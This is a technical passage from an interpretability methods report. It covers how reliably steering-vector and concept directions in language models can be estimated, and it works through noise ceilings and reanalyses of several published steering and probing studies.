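Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in architecture, size and training data as well as pretraining seed, so transfers between them do not isolate the effect of the seed. A direct test needs models trained with the same recipe that differ only in their random seed. MultiBERTs provides such a set for BERT, an older language model, and PolyPythias (2025) provides one for small text-generating models.

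Researchers could run the same contrast pairs through every model in such a suite and compare the resulting directions, either by mapping one model's activation space onto another's or by checking whether the cosines between directions follow the same pattern in each model. They could then repeat the comparison across model families. If directions agreed closely between seeds but poorly between families, the training recipe would affect them more than the random seed does.

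### Separating training variation from sampling noise

A low cosine between two training runs may come from the runs or from the prompts. To separate these, a researcher can train several models with different seeds and estimate the direction in each from at least two disjoint sets of prompts. Write each estimate as

v = δ + t + e,

where δ is the average direction vector over training runs, t is the deviation of one run and e is the sampling error. Let D, T and N be their expected squared lengths. If the deviations and errors are independent, the expected cosines are approximately

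within one run: W = (D + T) / (D + T + N)

between runs: B = D / (D + T + N).

Their ratio, B/W = D/(D + T), is the agreement between runs after removing sampling noise.

In both comparisons, the two directions must come from disjoint sets of prompts, because shared prompts would inflate B. Two prompt sets are enough for any number of models if the researcher compares one model's direction from the first set with another model's direction from the second.

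Suppose W is 0.90 and B is 0.72. The ratio B/W is then 0.80, and the shares of the total are 0.72 for D, 0.18 for T and 0.10 for N. The table shows how well the result would agree with a complete repeat of the same design, including new training runs and new prompts.

| Design | Expected cosine with a repeat |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.72 |
| One run with four times as many prompts | 0.78 |
| One run with unlimited prompts | 0.80 |
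| Average over four runs, each with its own prompts | 0.91 |

Using one set of prompts for all four runs would help less, because the prompt error they have in common would not average out.

For the insecure-code persona, W is about 0.98 and B is about 0.80, so variation between runs is roughly nine times the sampling noise. Averaging over four runs would raise the expected cosine from 0.80 to about 0.94, while collecting more responses from the same run would barely raise it.

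Training a model with four seeds gives six pairwise cosines between the estimated directions. These cosines are not independent, because each run contributes to three of them, so the error bar should come from a jackknife over runs. It will be wide with only four runs.

For separately pretrained models, the cosines between runs depend on a map between the models, while the cosines within a run do not. Error in the map usually lowers B/W, just as training variation does, so the ratio usually understates the agreement between runs. Dividing B/W by an estimate of m, such as the one from random groups of texts, partly corrects for this.

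## Can an unstable direction still steer a model reliably?

Steering only requires a vector that changes the output in the intended way, and many vectors may do that. Some researchers therefore think a low cosine between two estimates matters little if both have the same effect. Others treat disagreement in direction as a warning sign, because steering works worst on datasets whose contrast pairs point in different directions. The evidence for the first view comes from cosines between finished steering vectors, and the evidence for the second comes from cosines between each contrast pair's difference and the mean difference.

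### How much of the noise reaches the output

Suppose a researcher measures steering by the gap between the model's scores for two answers. Let g be the gradient of that gap, a vector that lists how fast the gap grows as each coordinate of the activation increases. For small α, adding αv changes the gap by about α g·v. If v = δ + e, where e is the sampling error, the change is

α (g·δ + g·e).

The error e affects steering only through its component along g. If e is as long as δ, the reliability is 0.5 and two estimates are about 60° apart. But if g has a cosine of 0.3 with δ and the error is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, g·e is typically only 5% of g·δ, so the two estimates would steer almost equally well. Rescaling both to the length of δ would weaken their effects equally, by about 30%.

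Concentrated noise is more harmful. If all the noise lay in ten dimensions that also contained g, g·e would typically be slightly larger than g·δ, and one of the two estimates might push the model the wrong way. The cosine between two estimates doesn't show whether the noise is concentrated or spread out.

### Vectors that behaviour cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot determine a steering vector even without sampling noise. Let J be the Jacobian of the model's token scores with respect to the activation. Adding αv to the activation changes the scores by about αJv. If the null space of J contains a nonzero vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many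 steering vectors are equivalent, and more behavioural data cannot single one out.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the null space is. Vocabularies have more tokens than activations have coordinates, so J could have no exact null space, and v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size indirectly, from how activations varied over 200 prompts. They found 57 to 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation in any model. Activations may also rarely vary along a direction that would strongly affect the output if they were moved along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation match the null space.

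They tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 contrast pairs at the middle layer of both models. They steered with this vector v and with an alternative, and scored the outputs with pre-trained classifiers. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as equivalent.

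| Alternative to v | Absolute Cohen's d, over traits and models |
|---|---|
| v plus a random vector at right angles to it, average of 10 draws | 0.06–0.19 |
| The same, average of 50 draws | 0.08–0.29 |
| The first principal component of the activations | 0.01–0.25 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with v plus a random vector on prompts like those used to compute v, prompts on other topics and prompts in other genres. Most differences were small to moderate, but Cohen's d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the first kind of prompt. They attribute these larger differences to the high variance of the classifiers' scores for the two traits. That explanation is doubtful, because Cohen's d already divides by the spread of the scores. In the ten-draw test, d was 0.19 or less for both traits.

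Every perturbed vector is the sum of v and an added vector. If the two are equally long, the sum has a cosine of 0.71 with v, and if v is four times as long, the cosine is 0.97. The test therefore resembles adding sampling noise to a good estimate, and the small effects are consistent with the calculation with g above. It doesn't test whether an unrelated vector would work.

The perturbations also changed the model's output, so they were not in its null space. In a separate test with added vectors as long as v, the perturbation moved the token scores 54–84% as far as steering did in Llama, and 85–105% as far in Qwen, but mostly in ways unrelated to the trait. The paper also cites as evidence the finding that adding a random vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector. This is expected from simple geometry, because replacing v both removes v and adds something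 new. If the model responded equally to all directions, adding a vector would change the scores 0.71 times as much as replacing v, and in Qwen it changed them 0.67–0.73 times as much.

The comparison with principal components is potentially stronger, since those vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 with v. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and Cohen's d was 0.19. But two partly opposite vectors should push sentiment in opposite directions if either has much effect, so this result would also be expected if neither did. Ruling that out requires the effect size of each vector relative to unsteered output. The paper plots scores from zero steering upwards but doesn't report those effect sizes.

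### Similar effects from vectors at right angles

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares steered with unsteered output. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered the models to mention the cue in their reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector computed from questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised the share of MMLU answers that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%. A vector from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, also worked on MMLU, although its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was only 0.04.

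However, the two vectors came from different layers, layer 3 for BBH and layer 10 for MMLU, and the researchers added each at its own layer. Layers 4 to 10 transform the effect of the BBH vector, so by layer 10 it may have produced a shift that resembled the MMLU vector. Adding the BBH vector at layer 3 and recording the change at layer 10 would test this.

Another comparison avoids the problem by keeping the layer fixed. The researchers built vectors in four ways: two kinds of difference of means, and two kinds of vector optimized to make the model write chosen sentences. On MMLU, all four raised acknowledgment of the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the differences of means, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. But the difference of means raised acknowledgment on GPQA by only 6 points,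 with a margin of error of 9, so the large shared effect and the low cosines come from different datasets. Measuring the cosines on MMLU would give much stronger evidence that nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect.

In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were also aligned, with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had little effect on two of the three datasets. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector depended mainly on the dataset it was applied to. That effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the target dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on the dataset it came from. Shared measurement noise inflates the 0.97. When the two effects were measured on separate test questions, the correlation was 0.75, which is consistent with a perfect correlation after allowing for the noise from the smaller samples.

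### When contrast pairs disagree

In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured steering separately for each input in 40 datasets. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half the inputs the wrong way. Part of the cause was the answer format. Some vectors worked much better for one answer than for the other, even though the researchers had randomized whether the target answer was A or B, and "Yes" or "No" where this applied. The average effect for each dataset was similar in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the difficulty seems to lie largely in the datasets.

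*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines whether activations explain why steering is unreliable. For each of his 36 datasets, Braun tested the vectors estimated from 250 pairs on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In datasets where the activation differences for individual pairs had a higher average cosine similarity with the steering vector, the average effect was larger and fewer inputs moved the wrong way. Both relationships were statistically significant.

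The link with the average effect is partly due to vector length. Pair differences that disagree cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter, and Braun added the vectors without rescaling them to a common length, so shorter ones shifted the activations less. The share of inputs pushed the wrong way is better evidence, because for small shifts, changing a vector's length doesn't change the sign of its effect.

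Class separation predicted the same outcomes. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = (distance between the class means) / (standard deviation within a class).

A high d′ means that the activations for the two answers barely overlap along the direction. Directions with a high d′ had larger effects and pushed fewer inputs the wrong way. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which covers 50 behaviours, found no link between the size of the separation and steering success. These results can both hold if steering success depends on the size of the separation relative to the spread of the activations. Two classes whose means are 10 units apart are clearly separated when the standard deviation is 2, but overlap heavily when it is 20. The length of a difference of means is therefore a poor predictor of steering success on its own.

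Braun concludes that steering fails when a behaviour's representation is too complex for a single direction, but describes the evidence as correlational. Other explanations are possible. A dataset might mix several behaviours, each with its own consistent direction, or the answer token might dominate the differences. Logistic regression separated the two classes with little overlap even in the least steerable datasets, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a linear classifier can almost always separate two classes when it is trained on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

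### Pairs that disagree can have a stable mean

In the noise model, the differences from two single pairs have a cosine of about 1/(1 + n₀), while the mean difference over n pairs has a reliability of n/(n + n₀). Adding pairs therefore raises the reliability of the mean towards 1 but doesn't change how well single pairs agree.

We can estimate both from the lengths that Braun measured. The difference for a single pair was on average about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If this ratio is q and the lengths vary little within a dataset, the average cosine between a single difference and the mean is about 1/q, and n₀ is about q² − 1.

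| Length ratio q | Single pair and mean | Two single pairs | n₀ | Reliability of a mean over 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 35 | 0.88 |

At a ratio of 4, the differences from two single pairs are almost at right angles, but two researchers who each averaged 250 pairs would get nearly the same vector. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain why steering failed on the least steerable datasets, and collecting more pairs would hardly have helped. The vector reliably estimates the average difference, but that average is small compared with how much the differences vary from question to question.

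A split-half test would miss this problem, because at a ratio of 4, vectors from two halves of 125 pairs each would still have an expected cosine of 0.89. Researchers who want to predict steering success should also report how closely the vectors from individual pairs agree.

### Higher agreement without better steering

If disagreement among pairs caused the failures, raising agreement should improve steering. Braun's comparison of seven prompt types can test this. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the pair differences agree much more closely. When the prompts had an instruction but no appended answer, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference in most datasets. Corrected for the overlap, this cosine implies an n₀ of about 1 or less, lower than in any row of the table.

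Steering did not become more reliable. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. The likely reason is that the differences agreed because every pair in a dataset contained the same contrasting instructions. Noël's framings produced near-perfect agreement between task halves in the same way. Agreement among single pairs may therefore help to compare datasets that use the same prompt format, but repeating the same words in every pair can raise it without giving a researcher any more control over the model.

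Braun tested every vector only on questions with no instruction or examples. Vectors from the other prompt types might have done better on prompts like those they came from.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about a vector

Suppose politeness vectors computed from two separate halves of a dataset have a cosine similarity of 0.3, but both make a model's replies more polite by the same amount. We can still say that vectors computed this way increase politeness, because both had that effect. But we can't say that either one is the model's representation of politeness, because the other half of the data supports a different vector equally well. For the same reason, we can't use the direction of either vector to conclude how close politeness is to agreeableness in the model.

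To test whether an unstable direction still steers reliably, a researcher can steer the same inputs with vectors estimated from separate halves of the data, then compare their average effects and the share of inputs that each pushes the wrong way. The comparison should include unsteered output and random vectors of the same length, because two vectors that do nothing also have equal effects.

Two steering vectors can have the same average effect but affect individual inputs differently. In Braun's comparison of prompt types, the effects of vectors from prompts with worked examples were negatively correlated, across individual questions, with the effects of vectors from several other prompt types. A claim about the average reply may therefore not hold for a particular reply.

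If Venkatesh and Kurapath are right about the null space, other vectors would have the same effect as even a perfectly reliable one. Using more pairs can make a difference of means reproducible, but successful steering cannot show that the model itself uses that direction rather than an equivalent one.

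## How closely can an estimate match a predicted direction?

Many different vectors can steer a model equally well, so a claim about one particular direction needs evidence besides steering. One option is to check whether the estimate agrees with a direction the researcher predicted before computing it. If the prediction is exactly right and the estimate differs from it only because of sampling error, the expected cosine between them is called the attenuation ceiling.

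### The attenuation relation

Let p be the predicted direction, a unit vector without noise, and let ρ be its cosine with the true mean difference δ. The estimate is v = δ + e, and its dot product with p is δ·p + e·p. The first term equals ρ‖δ‖. The second averages zero, because the error has nothing to do with the prediction. Noise therefore leaves the average dot product unchanged, but it lengthens v from ‖δ‖ to about ‖δ‖/√r. Dividing one by the other gives

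expected cosine ≈ ρ√r.

If the second direction is also an estimate, with its own independent error, the rule given earlier for two samples applies:

expected cosine ≈ ρ√(r_A r_B).

Setting ρ to 1 gives the ceilings, which are √r for a fixed prediction and √(r_A r_B) for two estimates. Dividing an observed cosine by its ceiling gives an estimate of ρ. Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904 for correlations between test scores.

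Suppose a researcher measures a split-half agreement of 0.60 and finds that the full-sample direction has a cosine of 0.52 with the prediction. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a full-sample reliability r of 0.75, so the ceiling is √0.75, or 0.87. The corrected cosine is 0.52/0.87 = 0.60, which is still an angle of 53°, so noise explains only a small part of the mismatch.

The raw 0.60 is too low to use as the ceiling, because each half contains only half the data and both halves are noisy, whereas the prediction is not. Dividing by it gives 0.52/0.60 = 0.87, an angle of 30°, which could make the prediction seem nearly right.

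| Split-half agreement | Ceiling for two equally reliable full-size estimates | Ceiling for a full-size estimate and a fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The mistake hardly matters at 0.90, but at 0.10 the proper ceiling for a fixed prediction is more than four times the raw figure.

The relation describes an average, and a single estimate can fall above or below it. If the noise spreads evenly over D dimensions that include p, the observed cosine has a standard deviation of roughly √((1 − r)/D). At r = 0.75, that is 0.05 for D = 100 and 0.16 for D = 10. The scatter will be larger if the prediction lies along one of the noisiest axes, and smaller if it lies along an axis with little noise.

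### Are two error costs mirror images?

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* tests a prediction about the angle between two estimated directions. The researchers asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes, and stated in the prompt how much worse one kind of error was than the other. The first direction is the average change in activations when the stated severity of a missed case rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm. The second is the average change when the stated severity of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a missed case.

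A higher penalty for missed cases should push the answer towards "high", and a higher penalty for false alarms should push it towards "low". The cosine between the two directions would approach −1 if the activations reflected these opposite effects, and 1 if they responded only to the larger number in the prompt.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the ceiling through the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. The mirror prediction was −1, and it fails whatever the ceiling is, because noise shrinks an expected cosine towards zero without changing its sign. Whether 0.8 amounts to complete agreement does depend on the ceiling. Noise alone would produce 0.8 if the split-half agreement were about 0.67, which seems unlikely with several hundred patients and prompts that differ only in a number.

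The researchers also split the two unit vectors into a shared part, which is half their sum, and a part specific to each cost, which is half their difference. If the cosine between the vectors is c, the squared lengths of these parts are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2, so a cosine of 0.8 makes the shared part 90% of the total squared length. The researchers report a shared part of 68% to 94%.

The ceiling has another flaw besides the sample size problem described earlier. The researchers estimated both cost directions from the same patients, but they calculated the ceiling from two halves containing different patients. A patient whose activations respond unusually to a larger number affects both cost directions and raises the cosine between them. The early layers may therefore reach the ceiling even if the true directions differ.

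A better comparison would estimate the missed-case direction from one half of the patients and the false-alarm direction from the other half. Dividing the cosine between these two estimates by the geometric mean of the two directions' split-half agreements gives ρ. The Spearman–Brown formula is unnecessary because every estimate in the calculation uses half the patients.

In a test that requires no ceiling, the researchers also applied each cost direction to held-out activations from the other cost. If the two directions were mirror images, each would rank larger costs below smaller ones, giving an AUROC below 0.5. The measured AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 1.00.

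### Does a memory prompt have its own direction?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used a raw split-half cosine as an upper bound. They studied models that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. In Qwen-3 8B, they presented the same facts both as retrieved memories and as ordinary context before the question. For each format, they computed a direction by subtracting the activation with no fact from the average activation with a correct or incorrect fact present.

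The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.736, while memory directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.942. In layer 34 alone, the figures were 0.548 and 0.952. Mao and colleagues concluded that the two formats rely on overlapping but distinct directions.

Correcting for sample size changes little here. The reliability of the full memory direction is about 0.97, and if the other direction is equally reliable, ρ is 0.76 instead of the 0.78 that the raw bound implies. The reliability of the other direction is a larger uncertainty, because Mao and colleagues split only the memory condition. The ceiling depends on the reliability of both directions, so it will be unknown until someone splits the ordinary-context data too.

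If the true directions coincided, a cosine of 0.736 would require the ordinary-context direction to have a reliability of 0.736²/0.97, or 0.56. Its ratio of noise to signal would then be about 26 times that of the memory direction. That is a large difference for two conditions with the same questions and facts, so the true directions probably differ, but a second split would settle whether they do.

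These vectors also seem to have only ten coordinates, one for each selected feature. Two random ten-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.32 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.736 is weaker evidence of overlap here than it would be in 4,096 dimensions.

Mao and colleagues also present steering results as evidence that the directions differ, but these results are hard to use as support for either reading of the cosine. Adding the memory direction changed the model's preference for the remembered answer by −2.30, while adding the ordinary-context direction under its own format changed it by +0.32. The memory direction runs from "no memory" to "memory", so adding it should have raised the preference. In another of their experiments, with the same model and steering strength, adding it did raise the preference, by 0.10.

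### Fourteen models and their patterns of cosines

Vicidomini used the full formula, with a reliability for each side, but applied it to correlations instead of cosines. The comparison covered fourteen models from six families. Directions from different models can't be compared directly because the models have different axes, so Vicidomini compared the patterns of cosines within each model. Every model has a truth direction for each of 33 categories of fact, each estimated from 60 pairs of statements. Taking the cosine between each pair of directions gives 528 cosines per model, and the agreement between two models is the correlation between their lists of cosines.

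Vicidomini measured reliability by repeating the procedure with four random draws of statements and averaging the correlations between draws from the same model. Each draw was full-sized, so these averages need no Spearman–Brown correction. If one model's lists have an average correlation of 0.80 across draws and another's have 0.90, the ceiling on the correlation between the two models' lists is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85.

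Among categories that the models could classify reasonably well, reliabilities ranged from 0.764 to 0.917. All 91 correlations between models were positive. After correction, they ranged from 0.488 to 0.983, with a mean of 0.798. The typical ceiling was about 0.87, so the average correlation before correction must have been near 0.69. Correlations averaged 0.076 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families. Vicidomini puts this difference at 3.8 standard errors, but each model appears in 13 comparisons, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

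A corrected correlation of 0.8 does not mean that the truth directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. If three directions have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 in one model and 0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 in another, the two lists correlate perfectly even though every cosine in the second is half as large.

Noise can also create agreement between two models' lists of cosines. Sampling error shrinks the cosine between categories i and j to √(r_i r_j) times its true value, so categories with unreliable directions have cosines close to zero. If the same obscure facts give unreliable directions in both models, both lists will have small entries in the same places. Repeated draws would reproduce those small entries, so the lists would look reliable, and correcting for their reliability would not remove the artificial agreement. Correcting each cosine before correlating the lists would avoid this.

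Vicidomini's exclusion of categories with an AUROC of 0.6 or less reduces the problem, but it changes which facts the result covers. In OLMo-2-1B, the exclusion raised reliability from 0.586 to 0.905 and left as few as 13 categories. The ceiling should be calculated from the same categories as the comparison. The comparison between OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-2-2b uses only categories that pass in both models, but Gemma's reliability is calculated from at least 27 categories.

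A low value also has to be interpreted against its ceiling. At an early layer, agreement between models averaged only 0.027, which Vicidomini presents as evidence that the later pattern doesn't simply come from the wording of the statements. But separate draws from the same model agreed at only −0.04 to 0.12 on average at that layer, so two models would show almost no agreement even if they had the same underlying pattern. The result shows that the early layer lacks the reproducible pattern of the later layers, but it can't show that the models differ there.

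### A comparison without a ceiling

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared directions estimated from activations with directions built from the model's weights. A language model acting as an agent calls tools, such as a weather service or an email program. For each tool, the researchers averaged the activations from two or three example requests. The difference between two tools' averages is a steering direction that can switch the model's call from one tool to the other. They compared it with an output direction built from the output weights for the tools' names, which convert the final activation into scores for the next token. The output direction is a fixed prediction because weights have no sampling noise.

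Wu and colleagues report that the two directions partly align. Suppose the cosine were between 0.12 and 0.24, with a chance level near 0.013. The cosine would be at least nine times the chance level, but the underlying alignment could still be weak or almost complete, because the averages contain so few requests. The table shows what these cosines would imply with two requests per tool for different values of n₀, the number of requests per tool at which reliability reaches one half.

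| n₀ | Reliability | Ceiling | ρ if the cosine is 0.12 | ρ if the cosine is 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

A cosine of 0.24 would mean that the steering direction was almost entirely a noisy version of the output direction if n₀ were 30, but mostly something else if n₀ were 0.1.

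Some behavioural evidence suggests that the tool directions are fairly stable, since steering hardly changed when Wu and colleagues rebuilt them from paraphrased requests. But changing which request they held out for testing moved the success rate by up to 19 percentage points, and different vectors can have similar steering effects. Comparing directions from single requests, then applying the Spearman–Brown formula, would give the missing reliability without extra resources.

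The researchers have better evidence than the cosine that the two directions differ. At the last layer, the output direction switched at least as many calls as the steering direction. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the steering direction switched more calls, and removing its output-aligned part left most of the effect. So the steering direction contains something that the output weights do not, though the experiment doesn't measure the angle between the true directions.

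### When two estimates share examples

The formula for two estimates assumes that their errors are independent. If c is the expected cosine between the errors, the relation becomes

expected cosine ≈ ρ√(r_A r_B) + c√((1 − r_A)(1 − r_B)).

The extra term is largest when reliability is low. The table assumes equally reliable estimates and c = 0.8.

| True ρ | Observed at r = 0.75 | Corrected | Observed at r = 0.18 | Corrected |
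|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 3.6 |

At r = 0.18, two unrelated directions would have an observed cosine of 0.66 purely because their errors agree. A researcher who didn't know the reliabilities would probably interpret that cosine as strong agreement.

Said and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared directions from original messages with directions from back-translations, which are the same messages translated into another language and back. All fifteen comparisons exceeded their reference score, the agreement that the reliabilities would allow if the errors were independent. This is probably because a back-translated message keeps its topic and much of its content, so the translated sample shares whatever was unusual about the original. The excess therefore isn't evidence that translation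 preserves the sentiment direction especially well.

Vicidomini found that giving one pair of models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-3B, the same statements raised the correlation between their cosine patterns by 0.035, with a standard error of 0.016. This inflation is small, as expected for two of the more reliable models in the set, but it could be much larger for less reliable ones. Vicidomini's main results compare different draws instead.

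The same caution applies to a prediction from another measurement. If that measurement used some of the same texts, the prediction shares some of the estimate's error and is not really fixed in advance.

### Corrected values above 1

The ceiling is smallest and hardest to estimate when reliability is low, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. For Yoruba sentiment in the smallest Gemma model, split-half agreement was 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. Suppose the full-sample direction had a cosine of 0.30 with a predicted direction. The estimated ceiling is 0.43, so ρ would be 0.70. At the top of the interval, the ceiling is 0.68 and ρ would be 0.44. If split-half agreement were below 0.047, ρ would exceed 1, and at zero or below, ρ would be undefined. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest match to a perfect one.

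For English in the same model, the ceiling is 0.96, and the same observed cosine would give a ρ of 0.31 with much less uncertainty. Using enough pairs is better than applying a large correction. At a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling for a fixed prediction is 0.95, so the correction hardly matters.

A corrected value above 1 can come from shared errors, from a reliability estimated from noisier data than the comparison, or from ordinary sampling error. Vicidomini treats such a value as a sign that the assumptions behind the correction have failed, but if a prediction is exactly right, about half of all unbiased estimates of ρ should come out above 1. Capping estimates at 1 before averaging would bias the result downwards. For example, 1.2 and 0.8 average 1.0, but the average falls to 0.9 if the 1.2 is reduced to 1.

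### Errors that repeat themselves

A ceiling accounts only for errors that vary between repeats. If every sample contains the same confound, the estimate converges on the wrong direction as samples are added, while its reliability still approaches 1.

The Yoruba messages in AfroLlama are an extreme case, because the estimated sentiment direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, ignoring sign. The split-half agreement of 0.943 still gives a ceiling of 0.985 for a fixed prediction. If a theory correctly predicted a sentiment direction at right angles to length, its cosine with the estimate could be at most √(1 − 0.997²), or about 0.08. This is so far below the ceiling that the correct theory would seem badly wrong. A prediction that happened to follow length would seem very accurate.

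The choice of estimator can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a probe that subtracts shared noise, the weights lie 45° from the difference of means. With unlimited data, the probe's ceiling is 1, but its cosine with a correct prediction of the mean difference is only 0.71. Before applying a correction, a researcher has to check that the estimator would reach the predicted direction with unlimited data.

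Predictions have systematic errors too. A language model's output weights act on activations after a final normalization step, which usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. A direction predicted for the activations before that step should include those factors. Later layers also transform a middle layer's activations before they reach the output weights, so a low cosine in a middle layer may reflect that transformation rather than a failed prediction.

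### Which repeats should set the ceiling?

The right ceiling depends on what the claim covers. In Noël's study of evaluation awareness, directions from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, which suggests a ceiling of about 1. Directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, which gives a ceiling of √0.375, or about 0.61. This report's calculation of 0.61 assumes that the framings are exchangeable, meaning that each is one draw from a pool of equally suitable wordings.

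Two directions that share no framing have an expected cosine of about 0.27, which lowers the ceiling to 0.52. If a direction from one framing pair had a cosine of 0.45 with a predicted direction for evaluation awareness, the corrected value would be 0.45, 0.74 or 0.86, depending on which ceiling the researcher used.

The low corrected value is right for a claim about that particular pair of prompts, and the highest is right for a claim about the average direction over all suitable wordings. But a single framing pair provides little evidence about that average. Dividing by 0.52 only estimates how well the prediction would match on average if someone collected more framings, so it doesn't replace that evidence. Using six framings of each kind would raise the ceiling to about 0.84.

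Other results from earlier sections lead to similarly different ceilings for a fixed prediction.

| What changes between repeats | Expected cosine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from one fine-tuned model (insecure code) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training seed of that model | about 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The model that wrote the stories (median concept) | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Speakers (happiness, five per group) | 0.60 | 0.77 |

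The researchers who studied clinical error costs resampled only patients. They also tested two paraphrases of the sentence about costs, and the wording greatly affected the models' answers. The two larger models responded to rising costs in the right directions under the original wording, but neither model did under either paraphrase. A ceiling based on resampling patients therefore supports conclusions about only one sentence. Wider conclusions about how a model represents costs would need directions estimated from several wordings.

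Mao and colleagues' comparison has the same limit, because they used only one memory format and one ordinary-context format. Two differently worded memory prompts might also have a cosine of 0.736, in which case the gap would have nothing to do with memory. The 0.736 should be compared with the cosine between two versions of the same format.

### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language model researchers. A brain score measures how well a computer model predicts recorded brain responses, for example to a set of pictures. The same picture evokes a slightly different response each time, so researchers show it repeatedly and estimate the reliability, r, of the average response. A perfect prediction of the underlying response would have a correlation of √r with the measured average. Dividing the score by √r therefore makes scores from noisy and clean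 recordings comparable.

The prediction in a brain score is often noisy because researchers usually fit a regression from the computer model's activations to the brain responses, and that regression has errors. Even a perfect model can therefore score below the ceiling, just as an imperfect map between two language models lowers the cosine between matching directions.

The ceiling also depends on whether researchers average the splits before or after correcting them. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* describes correcting each split first. The square root adds another nonlinear step. For the earlier pair of splits at 0.2 and 0.8, averaging first gives a ceiling of 0.82, while computing a ceiling for each split and then averaging gives 0.76. An observed cosine of 0.50 would correspond to a ρ of 0.61 with the first ceiling and 0.66 with the second. The difference shrinks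 as the splits become more alike.

Another method from neuroscience gives upper and lower bounds on the ceiling without using the formula. For the upper bound, researchers compare each person's data with the average over everyone in the study. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own data. They then repeat the comparison with that person left out of the average, which gives a lower bound because an average over a limited number of other people is still noisy.

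The same method works for directions. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model with four training seeds, and any two of the resulting directions have a cosine of 0.80. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.92 with the average of all four and 0.86 with the average of the other three. The ceiling for comparing a single run with a fixed prediction lies between these two values, at √0.80, or 0.89. A wide gap between the two values is a sign that there are too few runs to judge the prediction.

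### How to report a match

To judge how well an estimate fits a prediction, a reader needs the raw cosine, the ceiling, an interval for each, and a matched null. A researcher can produce them in the following order.

1. Fix the prediction before estimating the direction. This includes its sign, the layer, the token position and any rescaling of the activations. Choosing the layer with the best match afterwards would inflate the cosine, and the ceiling does not correct for that.
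2. Compute the raw cosine from all the data, and report it even if the corrected value is the main result.
3. Estimate the ceiling from repeats that vary whatever the claim generalizes over, such as topics, writers, framings or training seeds. State which of these varied and which stayed fixed. If the comparison involves two estimates, measure the reliability of both and keep their examples separate.
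4. Compute intervals for the raw cosine, the ceiling and their ratio. The ratio needs its own interval, because the same data determine its numerator and denominator. A jackknife that leaves out one topic or framing at a time, and recalculates all three values each time, takes this into account.
5. Compare the raw cosine with a matched null.

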